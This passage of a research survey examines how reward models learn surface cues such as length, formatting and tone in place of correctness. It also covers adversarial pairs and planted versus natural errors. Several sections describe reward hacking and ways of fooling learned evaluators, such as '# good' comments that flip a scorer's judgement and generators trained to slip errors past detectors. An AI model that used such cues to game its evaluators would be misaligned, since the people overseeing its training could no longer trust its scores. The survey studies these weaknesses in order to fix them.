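The rejected answers correctly include the copied question, but they also include the Norwegian answer, which is correct though unusual. The Scott answer is left out because both models overrate it. It could even become a *chosen* answer, since it is fluent and ordinary and the target model scores it above average. In the worst case, the resulting pair would train the reward model to score Scott above Amundsen.

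The human judgements give only a hint of how often good answers end up rejected. For two of the three leading reward models, about a fifth of the attacks failed according to those judgements, and most of those answers were presumably no worse than the ordinary ones. At that rate, about 200 of every 1,000 new pairs would have doubtful labels. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) warns of this noise. It therefore treats a high-scoring attack answer as bad only if, in the reward model's internal representation, its advantage lies in a different direction from the usual difference between chosen and rejected answers. This test is finer, but an unusual correct answer might also fail it.

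Search engines have a similar problem. *ItColBERT* (2026) notes that the top results from a good retrieval model are often correct answers that nobody labelled, and that using them as negatives teaches the model being trained to rank correct answers lower. Its developers discarded the top five results before choosing negatives.

In a controlled test, Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between reward models predicts answer quality. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, which made disagreement almost useless, and −0.70 for attack answers. The second correlation is probably so strong partly because the comparison model had learned from the same 70-billion-parameter model that later judged quality. They conclude that disagreement is informative only when it is extreme, and they acknowledge that Adv-RM misses bad answers that every reward model scores highly.

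Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no amount of comparing scores can fix this. Leaving aside offsets that apply to a whole prompt, they write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. In the simplest case the error is a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share plus an independent part $u$ of the judge's own. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

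The second formula doesn't include the shared error, so that error can be any size without making the judges disagree. If two reward models both give Scott 3 and Amundsen 1, Scott may be the better answer by 2, or both models may share an error. Moving any amount from "quality" to "shared error" leaves every score unchanged, so separating the two requires evidence from outside the judges or a further assumption.

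Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Afrin and Shihab give the effective number of judges as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Applied loosely to the nine judges, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44.

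Models seem especially likely to share factual errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A comparison model with different knowledge could therefore expose many of the target's factual errors, but only if we knew which model to pick for each question. Two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data, as in the controlled test, are about the worst choice for this.

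### Searching for fluent falsehoods

A search for factual errors therefore needs something besides a reward model to establish that the answer is wrong. In mathematics, a worked solution can serve this purpose. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to introduce errors into correct reasoning steps. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the step is correct by comparing its names, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. The reward model trains on an even mix of correct steps and incorrect ones, which come from both past and current generators so that it continues to detect old errors.

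The paper reports an average problem-solving gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, but a plain average over the five benchmarks and four solvers in its main table is about 2.3.

The closest 2026 work on facts is *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its detector reads a document and an answer and marks any claims that the document does not support. A generator built from the same base model tries to write unsupported answers that the detector will miss. The detector judges each answer ten times. The generator receives a reward of 0.7 if the detector catches the error three times, but nothing if the detector never catches it, because an error that is never caught gives the detector little to learn from.

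When this reward was used alone, the generator exploited it by writing correct answers, which the detector rightly did not flag most of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the known correct answer is missing from the text, or if the text names something found in neither the question nor the document. They also penalize refusals and empty replies. Nine of ten sampled answers contained a real error with the correctness checks, compared with none without them. Ten is a tiny sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

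Repeated rounds of self-play improved the detector. On RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked unsupported claims, its F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) rose from 67.4 before self-play to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning on the human labels, without self-play, reached 70.1. In a separate experiment on 11 other tests, two rounds raised a smaller detector's score from 82.5 to 84.4. When the generator stayed fixed, the same detector reached 83.3 after one round and then fell to 73.6. This is the best evidence so far that the search has to adapt as the model it attacks changes.

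Adapting the method to factual preference pairs would take some care, because the detector always has the document, while a reward model often has to rely on what it has learned. The checks also measure whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a correct remark that Amundsen sailed in the *Fram* counts as an error if the document never mentions his ship. The generator would get no reward for the false claim "Scott reached the Pole before Amundsen" unless it also named something new, because the claim contains the correct name. No published work appears to have run such a search against a preference reward model and then tested whether the model ranks true answers more reliably.

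## Why can a reward model learn a surface cue in place of correctness?

A reward model can fit one misleading pair either by rewarding correctness or by punishing length, as the toy model with the Amundsen and Scott answers showed. A training set usually mixes misleading pairs with many ordinary ones, in which the chosen answer tends to be longer, so what the model learns about length depends on the balance between the two groups.

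### The pull on a cue

In general form, the toy model's score depends on an answer's correctness $c$ and on a cue $s$:

$$r = a\,c + b\,s$$

Both weights start at zero. Write $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ for the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's value, so that the gap in scores is $g = a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta s$. Zhao describes reward-model training as logistic regression on such differences, which makes the gradient simple. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight on the cue by

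$$\text{change in } b = \eta \times \text{average of}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{g}} \times \Delta s\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, so a pair that it already ranks correctly with confidence counts for little. At the start every gap is zero and every fraction is one half:

$$\text{change in } b = \frac{\eta}{2} \times \text{average } \Delta s$$

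Correctness does not appear in this expression, so the cue gains weight whenever chosen answers have more of it on average than rejected ones, even if the labellers judged only correctness.

Suppose that the cue is length, with $s = 1$ for a long answer and $s = 0$ for a short one. In 70 per cent of ordinary pairs the chosen answer is long and the rejected one short, and in the other 30 per cent it is the reverse, so the average difference is $+0.4$. In adversarial pairs the rejected answer is always the long one, so the difference is $-1$. If adversarial pairs make up a share $p$ of the data, then

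$$\text{average } \Delta s = 0.4(1-p) - p = 0.4 - 1.4p$$

This is zero when $p = 0.4/1.4$, or about 29 per cent. The model starts to reward length if there are fewer adversarial pairs than this, and to penalise it if there are more.

### When the error is hard to see

A mix with 29 per cent adversarial pairs is balanced only for the first step. The errors in adversarial pairs are meant to be hard to spot, so suppose that correctness, as far as the network can detect it, differs by 1 in ordinary pairs but by only 0.2 in adversarial ones. Suppose also that $a$ has grown to 2 while $b$ is still zero. The gap is then 2 for ordinary pairs and 0.4 for adversarial ones. The fractions in the update are 0.12 and 0.40, so each adversarial pair counts more than three times as much as an ordinary one.

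The table shows the change in $b$ divided by the learning rate. A positive value means the model is learning to reward length, and a negative value means it is learning to penalize length.

| Share of adversarial pairs | First step | Once $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.200 | +0.048 |
| 10% | +0.130 | +0.003 |
| 20% | +0.060 | −0.042 |
| 29% | 0.000 | −0.081 |
| 50% | −0.150 | −0.177 |

The balance point has fallen from 29 to about 11 per cent. Training could also widen the gap in the adversarial pairs by raising $a$, but raising $a$ by 1 widens it by only 0.2, while lowering $b$ by 1 widens it by 1.

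When 29 per cent of the training pairs are adversarial and $a$ is held at 2, the loss is lowest at a $b$ of about −0.55. A reward model with these weights ranks every training pair correctly. It fails on pairs absent from training in which the long answer is right and the short one contains a subtle error, because the gap there is $0.4 - 0.55 = -0.15$. It could score a bare "Robert Scott" above a detailed and accurate account of Amundsen's journey.

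Difficulty filtering strengthens the pull, because any pair that the reward model being trained also misjudges has a fraction above 0.5. OffsetBias supplied about 11 per cent of the training pairs in Park and colleagues' reward-model experiment. This share matches the second balance point only by coincidence, since the numbers in the example are invented, but the bias could still reverse at a share well below 29 per cent.

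### Cues that separate the answers

*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the shortcuts that researchers have found in reward models. Misleading pairs can contain most of these features, but often the features are linked to the rejected answer where ordinary data links them to the preferred one, or the reverse. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted several such features in the 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX, the reward model to which Park and colleagues added OffsetBias. The middle column's figures for length, tone and sources come from that paper.

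| Cue | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Chosen answers average 167 words, rejected ones 140 | The rejected answer is often longer |
| Generator's style | In many judges' training sets, GPT-4 wrote most of the chosen answers | GPT-4 or Claude wrote every rejected answer in OffsetBias |
| Confident tone | 5.6% of chosen answers have an affirmative tone ("Sure, here are..."), against 5.2% of rejected ones | The generator states the error without hedging |
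| Named sources | 2.2% of chosen answers contain a link, against 1.9% of rejected ones | The error may come with an authority or an exact figure |
| Traces of the distractor | Absent | Only the rejected answer mentions a "handout" or a "leaflet" |

Reward models respond to the style of the model that wrote an answer. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on different base models scored answers from several language models. Each tended to score answers from its own base model's family a little higher than the other reward models did. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, also favored Tulu answers slightly more than those trained on Skywork data did.

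This matters for OffsetBias because its benefits may depend on who wrote its answers. Park and colleagues give two possible explanations. Training may have taught the models to concentrate on errors, or to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing, which other training sets had taught them to prefer. The second would be worse, because GPT-4 also writes correct answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction".

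One of OffsetBias's results suggests that the reversal did not go far, at least in the judge. The MT-Bench comparisons include answers from the same version of GPT-4 that wrote most of OffsetBias's rejected answers, and it was probably the strongest of the six models compared. A judge that had simply learned to mark down GPT-4's answers should have agreed less with people on this test, but adding the OffsetBias data raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts from 73.7 to 77.9 per cent. However, the OffsetBias pairs made up only about 3 per cent of the judge's training data, so the reversal may have gone further in the reward model.

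### One mixture cannot balance every cue

Different cues balance at different shares. If the ordinary data have an average difference $d$ in some cue, and the rejected answer in an adversarial pair always has the cue while the chosen one never does, the pull on the first step vanishes at

$$p = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

In the 700,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, 2.40 per cent of chosen answers and 1.74 per cent of rejected ones contain bold text. The difference is 0.66 percentage points, so adversarial pairs would cancel the preference for bold if they made up about 0.7 per cent of the data. For lists, the figures are 14.99 and 10.77 per cent, and the share needed is about 4 per cent. If every planted error came in bold, a share large enough to cancel the preference for long answers would far overcorrect the preference for bold. Adversarial pairs do nothing to correct the preference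 for a cue if their chosen and rejected answers don't differ in it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured format preferences directly. For each format, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed only the formatting. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted version about half the time, counting ties as half. The table compares FsfairX with its OffsetBias version.

| Format | FsfairX prefers it | After adding OffsetBias |
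|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Four of the six figures moved towards 50 per cent, though the change for links is too small to mean much. The preference for lists grew stronger. The mild preference for an affirmative tone became a clear preference against it. This is consistent with a reversed bias but does not prove one, because neither paper counts how often OffsetBias's rejected answers have such a tone, and merging the two networks may have contributed.

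### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted version labelled as chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred each format.

| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
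|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500. The linear model helps to explain why so few were enough. Two answers with the same content are equally correct, so $\Delta c = 0$ and the gap stays at zero until the weight on the cue changes. Until then, these pairs keep their fraction of 0.5 while the fractions of ordinary pairs shrink. Also, no other pairs pulled the cue's weight in the opposite direction.

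The added pairs put the cue in the chosen answer, whereas adversarial pairs usually put it in the rejected one. In the linear model, this only changes the sign of the cue's effect. If the network can't detect the planted error in an adversarial pair, that pair would act like the added pairs, because the cues would be the only difference the network could detect between the two answers.

Real networks may be less sensitive than the linear model to a cue when the evidence about it is mixed. *Spurious Tool Use*, a 2026 paper on agents trained by reinforcement learning, varied how often a cue in the prompt matched the use of a search tool. Agents learned to search whenever they saw the cue if it matched in at least 80 per cent of the training examples, but the habit largely disappeared at 70 per cent and below. The linear model predicts that the cue would still have an effect at 70 per cent.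 The experiment did not involve reward models, but by analogy it suggests that the consistency of a cue matters more than the number of examples. The pairs that Zhang and colleagues added were few but consistent. In a set of adversarial pairs, a cue that appears in every rejected answer is just as consistent, although ordinary pairs may offset it.

Deleting the pairs that contain a cue does not fully solve the problem. The reward model trained without any formatted pairs still preferred bold text 57.5 per cent of the time. With 200 test pairs, this is barely outside the range of chance, but if the preference is real, it must come from something other than those pairs, most likely the base model. In a second experiment, deletion removed 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on the filtered Chat Hard test fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. Adding a second output trained to absorb the effect of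 format brought both biases close to 50 per cent and kept Chat Hard accuracy at 72.8 per cent.

A bias in the reward model spreads to the language model that trains against it, because the language model can raise its reward more easily by adding bold text than by improving its answer. When the language model kept generating new answers for the biased reward model to label, it used the favored formats about as often after 20,000 training pairs as after 60,000 pairs from a single batch.

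### Swapping the format of a maths answer

RewardBench accidentally includes a surface cue that reveals which answer is correct. In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final result in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all of these pairs correctly from the formatting, without checking any algebra.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the results. The accuracy of a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from 95.3 to 72.7 per cent. Across ten models, the change in accuracy ranged from −22.6 to +0.9 points, with an average loss of 10.5. The swap also tended to lower the scores of correct solutions and raise those of wrong ones, as expected if the models were rewarding the box. But the accuracy of a model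 that used only the format would have fallen to zero, so most of them also used the content.

In another test, the researchers added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Comments don't change what a program does, yet the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 92.7 to 22.0 per cent. When both programs had "# bad" comments, its accuracy stayed at 92.7 per cent. The model evidently used the comments as a sign of quality.

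To make reward models steadier, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training answer and penalized any difference between the two scores. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of pairs, so for an answer $y$ with rating $q$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \big(r(y) - q\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(y) - r(\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and the average on altered ones, for reward models trained with and without the penalty.

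| Part of RewardBench | Original: without / with | Altered: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, altering the input lowered accuracy by 16.6 points without the penalty and by 8.7 points with it. About half of that difference comes from the penalty lowering accuracy on the original pairs, and on Safety this accounts for all of the smaller drop. But in the three categories other than Safety, the penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs, even though most of the alterations were nothing like paraphrases. Using the paraphrases only as extra training data helped less in those three categories.

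The method should do little against a cue such as tone, because the language model was instructed to keep the style when paraphrasing. It also can't correct a factual mistake. A paraphrase of the Scott answer is as false as the original, and a reward model can avoid the penalty by giving both the same high score.

Newer reward models have similar weaknesses. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a language model sometimes took the answer from a hint and worked backwards to justify it. Two leading reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series tended to score these fluent rationalizations above reasoning that had actually produced the answer.

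Newer benchmarks also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026) used an automated search to find features of RewardBench 2 that predict the label. In the Factuality part, markdown headers predicted it. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words, and they appeared mostly in rejected answers. A reward model that had only learned to punish long, heavily formatted answers could therefore do well on Focus, and a reversed bias would look like an improvement. The search did not involve any reward model, so it shows that the cues are available but not that high-scoring models use them.

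### Hiding the prompt

Before using a dataset, a developer can detect many surface cues by training a reward model on the answers without their prompts and measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs. If the label depends only on how well an answer fits its question, the accuracy should be about 50 per cent.

The check works best for off-topic pairs, because each answer is a good answer to some question. An accuracy of, say, 80 per cent would therefore have to come from cues such as length or the generator's style.

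When rejected answers contain planted errors, high accuracy without the prompt could come from either surface cues or factual knowledge. The sentence "Captain Robert Falcon Scott led the first party to reach the South Pole" is false whatever the question was, so a network that has learned some polar history can reject it without a prompt. The bare names "Roald Amundsen" and "Robert Scott" are true or false only as answers to a question. A developer can partly resolve the ambiguity by repeating the check with a model too simple to know any facts, such as one that receives only the length, the punctuation and counts of common words. If that model also predicts the labels, a surface cue is available, though the full reward model might still rely on facts.

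An accuracy near 50 per cent doesn't show that the data is free of surface cues either, because some cues depend on the prompt. An answer to the altered South Pole question contains the word "second", which is a cue only when read with a question about the first party. Similarly, agreement with a misleading leaflet can't be detected without the leaflet.

Several training methods build on the same idea. *RRM* (2024) distinguishes preferences that depend on the prompt from "context-free artifacts" and adds training data to weaken those artifacts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward into a part that needs the prompt and a part that does not, then uses the second part to prioritize training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt's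 intent from the answer and uses the decoder's error as an extra training signal. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent.

These methods suit cues such as length or an agreeable tone, but are less suited to facts. The truth of a complete statement doesn't depend on the prompt, so a method that suppresses everything independent of the prompt may also suppress some factual knowledge. Lu and colleagues' decoder probably wouldn't help with the South Pole question. The long Scott answer repeats the phrase "the first party to reach the South Pole", so the user's question is at least as easy to infer from it as from "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911".

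Removing the prompt from a trained reward model's input is a different test, since it shows what the model uses rather than what the data allow it to learn. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) ran this test on mathematics and found that deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting steps of the solution. *Poolwise* (2026) seems to conflict with that result. It scored answers with their own prompts, other prompts and a generic prompt, and found that whether an answer was paired with its own prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as which answer it was.

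The two findings are compatible. A worked solution often restates much of its problem, so a reward model can follow it without the question, whereas an answer placed under an unrelated prompt clearly doesn't match it. But detecting such a mismatch doesn't help the model choose between two answers that both address the question. The Amundsen and Scott answers both match the prompt, which raises their scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

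## Do lessons from planted errors carry over to errors models make unprompted?

Most of the errors a reward model encounters in use are natural ones. Training on planted errors therefore helps only if learning to reject them also makes the reward model better at rejecting natural errors.

The most direct evidence comes from the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, where each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues had nine language models answer each prompt both normally and with a system prompt that told them to make subtle factual errors. They then compared versions of the test whose wrong answers were all natural, all planted or a mixture. Reward models scored lowest on the all-natural version, and the team suggests that reward models are "adept at picking up on induced errors".

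The paper gives no accuracy figures for this comparison, so the size of the gap is unknown. The final test combines 213 natural and 269 planted items. These seem to be whole questions, since their total of 482 is close to the 475 in the published set. The leading reward model scores 84.6 per cent on Factuality. Even if it got every planted question right, it would have to get about 65 per cent of the natural ones right to reach that score. If natural errors are harder for this model too, its accuracy on them is roughly between 65 and 85 per cent.

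The labelling may have made the natural errors easier to spot. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. The team then grouped them in fours, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate answer in each group, and dropped the question if the two models disagreed. This removed about 30 per cent of the questions. A natural error that GPT-4o missed could not become a rejected answer, so the most deceptive errors are probably absent.

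### Blatant errors and easy questions

Reward models may find planted errors easier to reject because the errors are more blatant. One Factuality question asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. A wrong answer describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another gives each Test team at least four innings, when the two teams play at most four in total. Malik and colleagues don't identify which errors were planted, but the innings mistake is an easy one to make, while the bonus looks like something a model invented on request and takes very little knowledge of cricket to reject.

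Questions with natural errors may also be harder than those with planted ones. An item with only natural errors needs three wrong answers and a right one to the same question. Suppose nine models each answer once, and their mistakes are independent. If each has a 2 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, at least three will be wrong on only about one question in 1,600. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the nine answers will include at least three wrong ones and a right one 77 per cent of the time. Natural items therefore come mostly from questions that language models find hard, and a reward model built on a similar language model may well lack the same facts. Planted errors can go into any question, even an easy one such as who reached the South Pole first. Malik and colleagues note that using only natural errors limits the number of items, but they don't say whether they compared the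 versions on the same questions.

A third possibility is that planted errors leave traces in the writing. The team also compared items whose four answers all came from one model with items that mixed models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. In this test, the style of particular generators seems to reveal little about which answers are wrong. But a model told to make mistakes might write differently from the same model answering normally, and this comparison can't rule that out.

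### What "renowned" predicts

*UNMASK* offers a partial check for such traces. A language model proposed patterns without seeing the labels, each written as a simple computer test, such as whether an answer contains "###". The search kept only patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Three patterns survived in Factuality and 163 in Focus.

Three in four answers are labeled "rejected", so the precision figures look better than they are. The table compares them with this base rate, and its last column is calculated from the published odds ratios.

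| Pattern | Label it predicts | Answers with the pattern | All answers | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown section headers | Chosen | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| Many common short words | Rejected | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| "Known", "renowned", "famous" or "notable" | Rejected | 80% | 75% | 72% |

An answer that calls someone "renowned" is only five percentage points more likely than a random answer to be a rejected one. Headers are a much stronger sign, but judging by the figures, only about one answer in twenty has them. A reward model that relied on headers alone, or on the prominence words alone, and otherwise guessed would find the right answer about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for pure guessing. This assumes that the pattern occurs independently in each answer. These patterns can't explain scores above 80 per cent.

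It is also unknown whether these traces are related to planting. The search did not separate planted errors from natural ones, and "renowned" could just as well be a word that the weaker models in the pool tend to use. Simple computer tests can't detect subtler traces, such as a detail that sounds made up.

The search did not test whether reward models use any of these patterns, and models trained for other tasks did not always rely on patterns that predicted the labels. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, *UNMASK* edited ten predictive patterns out of the text and measured how the models' predictions changed. Of two older language models, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. On two collections of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns the paper could test, although they predicted the labels well.

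### A detector that learned the wrong errors

Research on detecting unsupported claims has compared planted and natural errors for longer than reward model research has. Detectors of unsupported claims read a text alongside its source document, so they don't need to know the facts beforehand. Their results show what can go wrong when someone trains a model on planted errors and tests it on natural ones, although these detectors are not reward models.

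Goyal and Durrett (2021) gave an early warning in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They trained small language models to detect errors in news summaries, using two kinds of artificial error. For the first, a program swapped names, numbers or pronouns, inserted a "not", or added noise such as a repeated word. For the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote a good summary, and they used its tenth-best attempt, which was more likely to contain a mistake than its best.

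The detectors scored over 90 per cent on artificial errors they had not seen in training. On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they scored between 64 and 77 per cent. On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, they scored between 51 and 54 per cent, where guessing scores 50. During training, their accuracy also fluctuated widely on real errors but stayed constant on artificial ones, so a developer who tracked only the artificial errors would not have noticed the fluctuation.

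Goyal and Durrett traced the failure to the kinds of error involved. About 60 per cent of the errors in XSum summaries introduced information missing from the article. The CNN and Daily Mail errors mostly came from joining or shortening sentences. One summary, for example, said two boys were in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital elsewhere after a trip there. Swapping a name or a pronoun rarely produces a mistake like that.

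Training on human-labelled real errors worked much better for XSum. With only 2,000 labelled summaries, compared with 40,000 or more artificial examples, the detectors scored between 66 and 79 per cent. But the best of them scored only 56 per cent on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where a detector trained on artificial errors had reached 77. Detectors therefore need training errors that match the ones they will meet, and natural errors from a different source can match them less closely than planted errors do.

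### Two cases where training carried over

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *HalluPeer*, which aims to detect false claims in scientific peer reviews, such as a complaint that a paper lacks an experiment it contains. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, add errors to human-written reviews by editing individual sentences. The instructions came from a list of 205 error types, such as changing the year of a citation. A screening step kept only error types that suited the sentence. For instance, a numerical error went only into a sentence with a number in it. A further check discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged.

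The team then fine-tuned language models to detect the errors. To check whether these detectors had merely learned Qwen3-32B's style, the team had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B plant errors in new test reviews. F1 scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors are unlikely to have relied on one model's style. But they could have learned to recognize machine editing in general, because in the training data a language model had edited every faulty sentence and people had written every sound one.

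Lin and colleagues annotated 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference by hand and found 20 false claims. None of these reviews contained planted edits, so a detector could not find the errors by spotting traces of the planting. A detector based on Qwen3-32B, trained only on planted errors in reviews from a different conference, caught all 20.

The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1 per cent of sound reviews. If each of the 20 errors was in a different review, that means about 250 false alarms, and only about one flag in fourteen was right. On planted errors, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged only about 4 per cent of sound reviews, a figure calculated from its precision and recall by assuming that half the reviews were sound. So its performance did not fully carry over, because it flagged sound reviews much more often. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting a paper's own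 exaggerated claims. The detector caught all 20 errors, but with so few to test on, its true detection rate could be as low as 83 per cent.

Reviewers made these errors, so the test doesn't directly show how well training carries over to the natural errors of language models. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*. Their chatbot receives a list of arguments on each side of a debate and has to summarize them without adding any. To create an error, they removed an argument from the list and left the chatbot's response unchanged. The response then contained an argument that wasn't on the list, but since nobody had edited the response, its wording couldn't reveal that the error was planted.

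They trained a classifier on about 500 examples, using only sound responses and artificial errors. The chance that it gave a faulty response a higher error score than a sound one was 99.8 per cent for artificial errors and 95.3 per cent for natural ones. For ambiguous natural errors, such as slight changes of meaning, it was 85.1 per cent. Adding 70 examples with natural errors to the training data lowered the overall figure for natural errors from 95.3 to 92.0 per cent. For the opposite fault, leaving out a supplied argument, the same addition raised the figure from 90.5 to 95.6 per cent. So here too, natural errors were not always the better training data.

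This method can't create a false claim. If someone deletes the line about Amundsen from a document on polar history, the answer "Roald Amundsen" is no longer supported by the text but is still true.

### Why the results differ

The three studies use different measures, but each measure can be read as the chance of picking the faulty text from a pair of one faulty and one sound text. For detectors that output only yes or no, this chance is the average of their accuracy on faulty texts and their accuracy on sound texts, with ties broken at random.

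| Study and material | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett, CNN and Daily Mail | Over 90% | 64–77% |
| Goyal and Durrett, XSum | Very high, no exact figure | 51–54% |
| Lin and colleagues, peer reviews | About 90% | 89% |
| Chang and colleagues, debate summaries | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The false alarms in peer reviews therefore don't account for the success. Even if the true detection rate were 83 per cent, that detector would score about 80, slightly above the best result on news summaries.

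A closer match between planted and natural errors probably explains much of the difference. Lin and colleagues used a long list of mistakes designed for peer reviews, and Chang and colleagues defined both planted and natural errors as an argument that nobody supplied. The name swaps used for news summaries didn't cover most of the errors the summarizers made. The drop on ambiguous errors fits this explanation, because the classifier had trained only on complete arguments.

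The two successful detectors may also have succeeded because they were larger. They had 32 and 62 billion parameters, far more than the networks in the 2021 study. A larger model may already be able to compare a claim with its source, so training only has to teach it which mistakes to look for. None of the three studies varied the match and model size separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

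A reward model often has no source document to check answers against, and the natural errors it misses may be the ones its own base model would make. The good results on peer reviews and debate summaries therefore probably overstate how well a reward model would do.

### A test that separates the explanations

An experiment could separate these causes by independently varying which model wrote the rejected answer and whether its error is natural or planted. It would use questions that one language model, A, answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The chosen answer would always be one of A's correct answers, and the rejected answer would come from either A or another model, B.

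To match severity, A and B would plant the same false claim as in the natural error. If both models sometimes name Scott unprompted, the experimenter would collect those answers, then tell each model to write an answer naming Scott. People who don't know where the answers came from would check that each one contains only this mistake and that the lengths are similar. A third group of answers, in which the models choose which mistake to plant, would show how much the results depend on that choice.

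| Rejected answer | Written by A | Written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A names Scott while trying to answer correctly | B does the same |
| Planted, assigned claim | A follows an instruction to name Scott | B does the same |
| Planted, free choice | A follows an instruction to make any subtle error | B does the same |

Each explanation for the RewardBench 2 result predicts a different pattern. The accuracies below are invented and show what a reward model might score if only one cause applied.

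| Why planted errors seem easier | Free choice | Assigned claim | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators choose blatant errors | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| The instruction leaves traces in the writing | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Natural errors come from harder questions | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last row is flat because all the rejected answers now respond to the same questions. If reward models detect a generator's style, the effect would appear as a difference between A's answers and B's, whether the errors are natural or planted.

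The same material can be used to test the effect of training on planted errors. Six reward models would each train on pairs from a different group, with the same number of pairs each, and a seventh would train without any of these pairs. All seven would then judge natural errors made on new questions by a third language model, which wrote none of the training answers. The lessons from planted errors carry over if training on them raises accuracy on this test, and planted errors can replace natural ones if they raise it by as much. A gain for the free-choice group but not for the assigned-claim group would suggest that variety matters more than realism.

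The experiment would need about 1,100 questions per group to reliably detect a difference between 75 and 80 per cent if the groups are independent, though probably fewer if they share the same questions. With 213 natural and 269 planted questions, as in RewardBench 2, the margin of error on the gap for a single reward model is about seven or eight percentage points.

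## How can pairs be built so that only correctness separates them?

If longer answers are chosen as often as they are rejected, a reward model gains little by tracking length. Developers can restore that balance with extra pairs or new labels, or they can make the two answers identical except for the mistake, which leaves little to balance. Each method makes an assumption about the data that is sometimes false when rejected answers are written to mislead.

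### Borrowing answers from other questions

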